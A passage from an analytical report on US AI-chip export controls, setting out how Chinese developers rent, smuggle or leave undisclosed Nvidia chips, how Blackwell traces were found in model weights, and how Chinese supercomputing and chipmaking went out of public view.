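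On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry warned that the country would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The statement named no measure and set no date, which left Beijing free to choose its response while trade talks were under way and several suspensions were due to end in January.

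### A data centre between two governments

Suppose an operator in Johor has 3,000 H100s, rents 1,000 of them to a Shanghai developer, and has a sales subsidiary in Shanghai. The developer has access to about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a US licence by about 17 February 2027.

If the operator applies for a licence, it must tell BIS about its tenant and risks a refusal. If it ends the contract, the tenant may sue the subsidiary. If it carries on without a licence, BIS may cut off its supply of new chips. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the contract would bring a further $20 million in profit, that the tenant would claim $60 million in damages, and that BIS has a 50% chance of discovering an unlicensed rental and cutting off the operator.

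expected cost of dropping the tenant = $20 million + chance of losing the lawsuit × $60 million

expected cost of keeping the tenant = 0.5 × value of future chip supply

| Operator's situation | Cost of dropping the tenant | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Future chips worth $150 million, 30% chance of losing in court | $38 million | $75 million |
| The same, but with no business or assets in China | $20 million | $75 million |
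| The same as the first case, but a Chinese blocking order raises the chance of losing to 90% | $74 million | $75 million |
| Future chips worth only $30 million, 30% chance of losing | $38 million | $15 million |

As the model of hiding predicts, only the operator with little need for new chips keeps the tenant. For an operator with a subsidiary in Shanghai, a Chinese blocking order would almost offset the American threat, and the order combined with any Chinese fine would outweigh it. An operator without assets in China could largely ignore the order. China therefore has the most influence over companies that do business in both markets.

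The operator could instead cut the tenant back to 750 chips, which give access to about 11.9 million TPP, just under the US threshold. This would probably be lawful if BIS did not add other Chinese tenants to the total. Some operators may prefer it to choosing openly between Washington and Beijing. The reduction would look like compliance in BIS's records, although the tenant would keep three-quarters of its chips.

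### Would the cooperation last?

Fear of losing chips is the best explanation for most of what Malaysia has done. Johari told operators on 18 November that those unwilling to comply with US rules "should not operate in Malaysia", while he was still asking Washington what the rules required. The government did not explain why it supported the policy, as it might have if it agreed with it. Malaysia also had its own reason to object to smuggling, since false paperwork undermines its customs service, and its permit rule predates the November 2026 licence requirement by more than a year. But Malaysia could follow US rules without sharing the aim of limiting Chinese AI.

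Singapore more plausibly agrees with the United States, at least about dishonesty in trade. Its fraud laws would remain if BIS withdrew the chip controls, but there would be fewer cases to prosecute because traders would no longer need to lie about where the servers were going.

Cooperation in the Gulf will probably last as long as the United States supplies chips that G42 and Humain cannot get elsewhere. The arrangement would be less valuable to them if Chinese chips improved or an American supplier stopped delivering. The companies could also decide that further reporting was not worth the trouble once they had enough chips.

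These cases cannot test the prediction that host governments cooperate more when they need American chips, because all the governments involved need them. A useful comparison would be a country with large data centres but little demand for Nvidia's products, and there is no obvious candidate yet.

Some effects could still outlast the pressure. If Malaysia builds a register of chips and customers, officials can use it whatever the next US administration decides. The American suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied had not replaced their lost customers after three years, so commercial relationships may recover slowly even when rules change. But Malaysia's disclosure duty depends on the American control list, so operators would no longer have to declare a chip if BIS stopped controlling it.

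The planned duty does not cover Chinese-made chips. An operator could replace its Nvidia servers with Huawei ones and keep its Shanghai tenant, and the Malaysian register would record neither the chips nor the customer. On 1 December, Johari encouraged operators to go ahead with their projects because other chips "are fine".

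## Have AI developers hidden the computing power they use?

A Chinese developer can rent American chips abroad or use ones smuggled into China, and in either case it may not disclose what it used. Accusations of hidden computing often fail to distinguish between renting, smuggling and nondisclosure, though the law treats them differently. Renting abroad was legal, or at least tolerated, until the remote-access rule of November 2026, while smuggling breaks US law. Not disclosing hardware usually breaks no rule, and American laboratories often don't disclose theirs either.

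### How much do Chinese developers rent?

IFP estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad gave China the equivalent of 1 million H100s, out of a total of 4.6 million. It expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The rented share would therefore rise from about 22% to 32%. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, gives the shares as a quarter and a third.

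IFP's total combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. Analysts usually convert different chips to a common unit by dividing each one's peak speed by that of an H100. Manufacturers publish the speeds, but nobody publishes how many chips Chinese customers rent, so analysts have to infer the number. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that if cloud providers keep track of it, they do not share it with the US government either, as far as its author knows.

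The inferences can change a good deal. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China rented more than a third of its computing power. By November it had built a new model and lowered its estimate to about a fifth, as it explains in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Rented chips matter more for training than that share suggests, because they are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk, which calls its numbers illustrative, estimates that rented chips supply a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

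Before the remote-access rule, IFP forecast that rental would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents China would add, or 43%.

### Were the rented chips hidden?

The biggest rented clusters are easy to spot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power it counts. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs two of the three, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. (The Straits Times' source put TikTok's share below 40%, but of DayOne's bookings, not its revenue.) DayOne doesn't name the customer but gives enough detail for an investor to guess who it is.

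Much of this renting began openly as a response to the controls. After Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved training to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. A disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026 showed that the two companies had also applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is about as much computing as ChinaTalk thinks China rents in total. The companies had been willing to declare this computing to the US government, but BIS returned every application without action.

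Smaller customers were sometimes just as open. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* summarises the cases. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips. A research institute in Suzhou advertised for 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips, and published which company won the contract.

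These tenders were public, but the cloud provider might not have known who the customer was. All four organisations that named Amazon as their provider used it through Chinese intermediaries. Buying through a reseller is common in public procurement, so it does not prove that they meant to hide. After Reuters asked questions, Amazon changed or removed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language pages. This made the trade slightly less visible but did not necessarily reduce it.

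### When a data centre asked for a local name

A June 2025 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint, gives the clearest evidence that scrutiny made ownership harder to see. In March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers trained a model and returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results. If each server had eight H100s, the company had access to about 38 million TPP, three times the current licensing threshold.

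The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Later that year, Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of who was using their chips. The data centre then asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less attention. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The year before, the engineers had carried their hard drives in one piece of luggage. This time they split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

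This is unusually good evidence because the developer, the landlord and the kind of work stayed the same while scrutiny increased. The landlord, which needed Nvidia's goodwill, proposed the change, as the model of hiding predicts for a company that risks losing supplies. But this is one unnamed company, and the account relies on anonymous sources. It also concerns private audits at a time when the US had no clear licence requirement for such rentals.

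Some analysts thought that leaving cloud rental unregulated would keep Chinese developers visible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that unregulated access has benefits, including letting Washington observe Chinese technology companies and giving it leverage for later. The Malaysian case suggests that these companies were already becoming harder to observe before rental needed a licence. The argument also assumes that US officials are monitoring rentals, which is doubtful if providers do not report their Chinese customers. It applies better to American cloud companies, whose records US officials can demand, than to a small Malaysian operator.

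### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely. A researcher at the Institute for Progress estimated that about 100,000 controlled chips were smuggled in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reports Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination.

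The different periods explain only a little of the gap between the estimates. At the 2024 rate, two years of smuggling would bring in 200,000 chips, a tenth of the higher figure. The definition of "advanced" could explain more, since an old, slow chip and a Blackwell each count as one chip.

The figure of two million smuggled chips would be hard to believe if they were all as powerful as an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from every source. Two million smuggled H100s would leave only 800,000 for legal imports, Chinese production and rental. Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators over the same two years, according to Epoch's own data, so most of the smuggled chips would have had to take other routes.

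The value of the trade is another check on these estimates. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is 25,000 chips in a few months, which fits the lower estimate far better. The $1 billion may cover only the shipments that reporters could trace.

Another approach is to work out how much computing China's AI services need and compare it with the chips it is known to have. ChinaTalk made the first half of that calculation separately, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It estimated that running and training Chinese models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment:

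558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This agrees with the count of chips, but ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. That gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, a range too wide to show whether a million chips were smuggled.

The quality of Chinese models also doesn't show whether developers have hidden chips. IFP calculates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should put its models about 13 months ahead, but estimates the actual lead at 6.5 months. A large undeclared stock of chips could explain the smaller lead, but IFP attributes it to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, but skilled engineering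 could explain the rest as easily as smuggling could.

### What developers disclose about their hardware

Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. But these developers seldom disclose which chips they used for a particular model, how many they used, or where.

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish their models. They found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of them. Their test was generous, because a reference to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, was enough to identify the supplier even if the developer named no chip.

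Companies that keep their weights private, many of them American, are no more forthcoming. Epoch's database of notable models records the training hardware for only 38% of those with private weights. Ríos and colleagues note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips it used for which model, although press reports link both companies to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

DeepSeek appears to have become less open about the chips it uses. Ríos and colleagues can state that it trained its 2024 model, V3, only on Nvidia hardware, but for V4, released in April 2026, they have to rely on reports of a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports do not mention training on Huawei chips either, and the company can buy those in China without smuggling them, so a wish to hide banned American chips cannot be the whole reason for its silence.

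Other Chinese developers do name domestic hardware. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of its own AI chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Announcing a model trained entirely on Chinese hardware pleases the government and advertises the company's engineering, so these announcements are a poor guide to how open these companies would be about using Nvidia chips.

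### Did Chinese laboratories use banned Blackwell chips?

Nvidia's Blackwell chips followed its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The US does not allow Nvidia to ship Blackwell chips to China. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them, apparently in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces before release. White House adviser Michael Kratsios later claimed, citing US intelligence, that Moonshot had used banned chips. Neither official published technical evidence.

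On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group Unemployment Labs, reported traces of Blackwell chips in six models released since April: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

His method uses the random-looking numbers with which a model's weights begin. Software generates them from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among thousands of parallel workers on the chip. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the list of weights. With 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. In general:

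position of a worker's nth number = worker's place in the line + (n − 1) × number of workers

The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has, each of which handles 2,048 of them according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Applying the simplified scheme to real chips gives these positions:

| Chips | Processing units | Workers | Position of the first worker's second number |
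|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

So the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on each group of chips. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. Anyone who can find the seed can run the software again on different groups of chips and see which group reproduces the unchanged numbers.

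DePue tried to reproduce values from Chinese AI models on physical chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the remaining eight. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For the older V3, however, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows he tested from Kimi K3.

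A search through about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts will produce some matches by chance, so DePue also tested his results on weights he had left out of the search. He estimated that the best chance match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

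AMD's MI300X can produce the same arrangement if someone switches off about half of its processing units. DePue used other details of the numbers to rule this out for V4-Flash, and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. This explanation would not help the developers much, because the US also restricts exports of that chip to China.

The technical case is strong for V4-Flash and reasonably good for the others, but few outsiders have checked it. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he does not name them, and their employers compete with the companies he accuses. By 14 November, DePue's public files covered five sets of weights but omitted V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, as Soha reports.

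Even a perfect match identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. In passages quoted by The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Unemployment Labs acknowledges that such a match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", and that the traces cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export law.

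Whether anyone broke US law depends on where the chips were. If Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly did. If the same chips were in Malaysia, an operator could have bought them lawfully and rented them out before the remote-access rule, although BIS now argues that some such rentals already needed a licence.

Rented computing power could account for all six models. DePue's group estimates that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, though it has little confidence in these numbers. By TPP, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so 12,000 B300s would equal about 41,000 H100s, or about 4% of the capacity that IFP thinks China rents. The Wall Street Journal has also reported on 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, so large Blackwell clusters existed abroad.

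Rental is especially plausible for Moonshot. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who lists Moonshot and Alibaba among the developers that depend more on overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. It is less clear whether DeepSeek rented. The Financial Times' sources said in 2025 that it trained inside China on a stockpile of Nvidia chips from before the latest bans. Chips from the Hopper generation or earlier could not have left Blackwell traces, so DeepSeek either rented newer chips or obtained some in China.

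None of the four companies had commented on DePue's findings in the coverage that The Vanguard reviewed. Moonshot faced earlier accusations of training on restricted chips abroad and distilling American models, which China's embassy called entirely unfounded. The official who spoke to Reuters in February predicted that DeepSeek would remove the traces. If the official meant V4, either the prediction was wrong or DeepSeek missed some. A company determined to hide its hardware would probably not have published the file that identified it.

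The absence of Blackwell traces does not prove that a company followed the export controls either. The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carry Hopper traces. But the H100, which the US also bars from China, leaves the same pattern as the H800, a weaker version that Chinese companies could once buy legally.

### Are the controls the cause?

Developers could be withholding figures on their computing power largely to protect commercial secrets. A rival could estimate a model's cost from the number of chips and the training time, which is presumably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those figures.

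Beijing offers lower taxes and cheaper power and water to data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). A Chinese developer might therefore also want to hide its Nvidia chips from its own government. The Institute for Security and Technology sees no sign that permission to sell H200s has changed China's drive for its own hardware.

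Developers may also fear US action against the models themselves. Washington has discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers were worried about a ban. Admitting to using banned chips would give supporters of a ban an argument. This motive for concealment comes from US policy, but it might remain even if the chip controls were lifted.

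The controls may even have made Chinese developers more open by encouraging them to publish their models' weights. A company that lacks the chips to serve its customers can then let foreign hosts run the model on their own hardware. Mint's 2025 article on China's shortage of computing power gives this as a reason why DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models. Those releases made DePue's analysis possible. Nobody can examine the weights of a closed American model in the same way, so critics can say much more about the hardware of the companies that publish the most.

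### What comparison would isolate their effect?

Comparing Chinese and American developers before and after a rule would not separate the effect of the controls from the effects of Beijing's pressure and other influences on Chinese companies. A better design would also compare developers within each country. In China, it would compare developers using the most tightly restricted chips with those using chips they could buy lawfully. Dividing American developers by the same chips would show whether companies everywhere are more secretive about their newest hardware.

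The percentages below are illustrative and give the share of models whose developers name the training chips.

| Group | Before a new rule | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers, restricted chips | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Chinese developers, permitted chips | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| US developers, the same restricted types | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| US developers, other chips | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

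The effect of the rule is the difference between the Chinese groups minus the difference between the American ones:

(−40 − (−15)) − (−15 − (−10)) = −20 points

Silent developers are hard to sort into groups because nobody knows which chips they used. DePue's method partly solves this, because it can identify the generation of Nvidia chip without the developer disclosing it. However, it works only on models with open weights, and it cannot distinguish a lawful H800 from a banned H100. The comparison would also miss some of the effect if Beijing put more pressure on companies that used American chips than on those that used Chinese ones.

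In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of H200s case by case, which allows a second test of whether the controls cause the silence. If they do, Chinese developers should have become more willing to name H200s since then. Continued silence would suggest that commercial secrecy or the Chinese government is the cause, although developers might also be waiting to see whether the new policy lasts.

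To detect hidden ownership, researchers could use company registers to compare Chinese tenants that rent AI servers in Malaysia with Chinese tenants that rent ordinary ones. If only the AI tenants began listing local directors and offshore parent companies after the audits of late 2024, the request the Wall Street Journal described was probably part of a pattern.

Models that developers released before 12 November 2026 are the most useful for identifying training hardware. Developers now know that their weights can reveal which chips they used, and any who want to conceal this can remove the traces or stop publishing the weights.

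## Have the controls driven chipmaking and supercomputing out of sight?

Chinese supercomputing centres used to compete openly for places on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator times its machine solving a standard set of linear equations and submits the result. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, recalls in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that Chinese institutions were keen to take part and that countries saw a place in the top ten as a trophy. After a series of additions to the US Entity List, the Chinese centres stopped submitting their fastest machines but kept running them.

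### The machines missing from the Top500

The first US listing did not drive Chinese supercomputing out of sight. In February 2015, the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, saying that it used US processors in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. HPCwire (2019) reports that the 2015 US export restrictions accelerated China's own supercomputer programme. In June 2016, China openly took first place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking with Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors. In 2018, state media announced three prototypes of exascale machines, which perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. On 17 June 2019, a Chinese professor, Depei Qian, presented the country's exascale plans at an international conference.

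By the end of that month, all three organisations leading the exascale programme were on the Entity List. In April 2021 the US Department of Commerce (2021) added seven more, including the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, citing their role in building computers for China's military.

The exascale machines never appeared on the Top500. Outsiders learned that two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, were running when scientists described work on them in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), both have reached 1.3 exaflops, and OceanLight passed the exascale mark in March 2021. That was a month before the US listed the Wuxi centre that runs it, but the next Top500 came out after the listing. Dongarra later warned that a third unlisted machine had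 apparently come online, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*.

Accounts differ on when China withdrew. insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, to 2023. A complete withdrawal in 2017 seems unlikely, because China's lead was still growing on the November 2019 list, where it had 228 systems to America's 117. China probably held back its fastest machines first and ordinary ones later. DIGITIMES notes that China contributed no new systems to the June 2023 list. As newer computers elsewhere overtook the old Chinese ones, China's total fell to 40 by November 2025 and to 18 by November 2026.

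That fall overstates the secrecy. Operators everywhere now put much of their new hardware into AI data centres that do not enter the ranking, and only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). DIGITIMES suggests that Inspur, a Chinese server maker, has fewer machines in the ranking because the US put it on the Entity List in March 2023. But a shortage of chips cannot explain why machines that scientists were already using are missing from the ranking.

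The evidence about motive is consistent but indirect. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. A Chinese scientist involved in the work said in South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) also attributes the earlier restraint largely to sanctions. Their agreement is more convincing because they have different loyalties, but none of them claims to have given the order.

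The centres may also have been protecting a supplier. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) describes industry concern over whether Chinese supercomputers used chips made by TSMC. Publishing details of a processor could have helped US officials identify the factory that made it.

China left its exascale machines off its domestic ranking too. When a new computer, LineShine, topped that ranking in November 2026, its operators said it was 4.5 times as fast as the previous year's winner. LineShine's speed was 2.198 exaflops, so the 2025 winner must have reached about 0.49 exaflops, well under half the speed of OceanLight.

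### Why did China come back?

LineShine, a supercomputer at the Shenzhen centre that the US put on the Entity List in 2021, took first place on the Top500 in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) described it as "previously unlisted". Addison Snell, who heads a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's decision to submit the machine, but not by its speed.

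Tom's Hardware points out that LineShine has no Western parts for Washington to cut off, so the centre risked little by declaring it. But the centre has not disclosed who designed the processor or which factory made it. Analysts attribute the design to Huawei, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, is the obvious candidate to have made it. Those companies may still have foreign suppliers to protect, which could explain why the centre published the speed but withheld the names.

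OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were both missing from the November 2026 list, although their reported speeds would have put them in the top five, so one submission does not mean that China has ended its secrecy.

### What phones revealed about SMIC

By 2022 SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip, according to the Bulgarian business site Money.bg, although it could not buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that leading foundries use for their finest patterns. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without naming the manufacturer of its processor. Engineers outside China took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor with a second-generation 7 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. A later analysis found that the Kirin 9030 processor, from late 2025, came closer to the transistor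 density of 5 nm chips.

SMIC made these chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer, a technique called multiple patterning. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, told Tom's Hardware that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper once a layer needs four. Each exposure must also line up with the earlier ones, so errors accumulate. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the chips, for instance, 40 extra exposures would leave about 67% working (0.99⁴⁰).

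The results are respectable but not close to the best. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the top version of the Kirin 9030 performed at launch like a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

Anyone can buy a Huawei phone and take it apart, so SMIC cannot hide the quality of the chips it makes for those phones. Outsiders can learn little from a teardown about how many such chips SMIC makes or how many it has to throw away. They cannot take apart a processor that never leaves a guarded data centre, which is why none of them has documented how LineShine's processors were made.

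### A toolmaker without a website

Chinese companies are now trying to replace the DUV machines too. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started mass production of immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that the state-owned company has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders backed it in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about S$1.3 billion.

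The same source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from two other lithography companies, including Yuliangsheng. Public records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai. Yuliangsheng came out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the Financial Times says has close technical and business ties to Huawei. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. But Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that Huawei funds companies across the lithography industry and helps them place their machines in Chinese factories, including SMIC's.

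Outsiders can therefore trace links between these companies but cannot tell who controls them or how many programmes there are. The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports a plan to make 12 by the end of 2026 and names Yuliangsheng. The two reports may describe different production lines or give conflicting accounts of the same one. Both totals are small compared with the roughly 130 comparable machines that the Dutch company ASML expects to deliver this year.

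The ownership matters under the controls because a foreign supplier that checks Aishengna against the Entity List needs to know whether the company is independent or a project of Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019. The machines also still depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably came from the second-hand market.

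### The secret lithography prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported on the most secretive project in an investigation that Daily Sabah reprinted as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

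Some recruits received identity cards in false names, which another person confirmed to Reuters. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and kept its own teams apart so that few employees knew the extent of the work. According to the two sources, the project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. One of the two and another source said it also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded.

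The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was optics, because the team could not get mirrors as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

Later evidence confirms only part of this account. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Huawei's Richard Yu told foreign journalists in September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, but he gave no timetable and did not describe the Shenzhen machine. That autumn, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the source's claimed output as just over 15 watts, apparently measured where the light originates. Early versions of one ASML production series delivered 125 to 150 watts after the light had been collected and focused, which was still too little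 for high-volume production.

Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One suggested that Chinese announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. Another suggested that state-funded projects need results to show. Chinese organisations therefore have reasons to exaggerate some work in public while concealing the rest.

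The doubts conflict with Reuters' sources less than they seem to, because a prototype that makes a few working chips in 2030 would still be far from a machine that a factory could run every day. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. If China took half as long, counting from early 2025, it would make commercial chips in 2034.

### How much computing could be hidden?

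Supercomputers account for little of the computing that matters for AI. LineShine came fourth on a Top500 test that allows less precise arithmetic, closer to what AI training uses. It reached 7.92 exaflops, about the theoretical peak of 8,000 H100s. Even several undisclosed machines of this size would add little to a national total in the millions.

China publishes such a total. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). If this figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, dividing it by the H100's 989 trillion operations per second gives about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The table compares the official figures with two estimates by outside analysts, after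 subtracting the chips that China rents abroad.

| Estimate | Date | Inside China, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ministry | September 2025 | 1.1 million |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Under 1.9 million |
| Chinese ministry | September 2026 | 2.6 million |
| IFP | October 2026 | 3.6 million |

ChinaTalk's estimate fits the official figures well, since steady growth between those figures would give about 1.8 million at the end of April. IFP's estimate is about a million higher than the ministry's total. Some of that difference could be computing that owners did not report to the ministry, but IFP may also count more kinds of chips or have estimated too high. If the ministry counts 8-bit operations, its total falls to 1.3 million and the difference grows to 2.3 million.

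The official total does not separate Chinese chips from Nvidia's. Foreign suppliers have sales records for the Nvidia chips they sold, even if some were later diverted, but none for a Huawei Ascend processor made by SMIC. So the United States can see least of the computing that comes from chips made in Chinese factories. Yu conceded in September that China's advanced factories could not meet demand, which includes Huawei's own demand for Ascend chips. IFP likewise expects Huawei's output to fall well short of Chinese demand.

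The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a separate limit:

maximum number of accelerators = HBM available ÷ HBM in each accelerator

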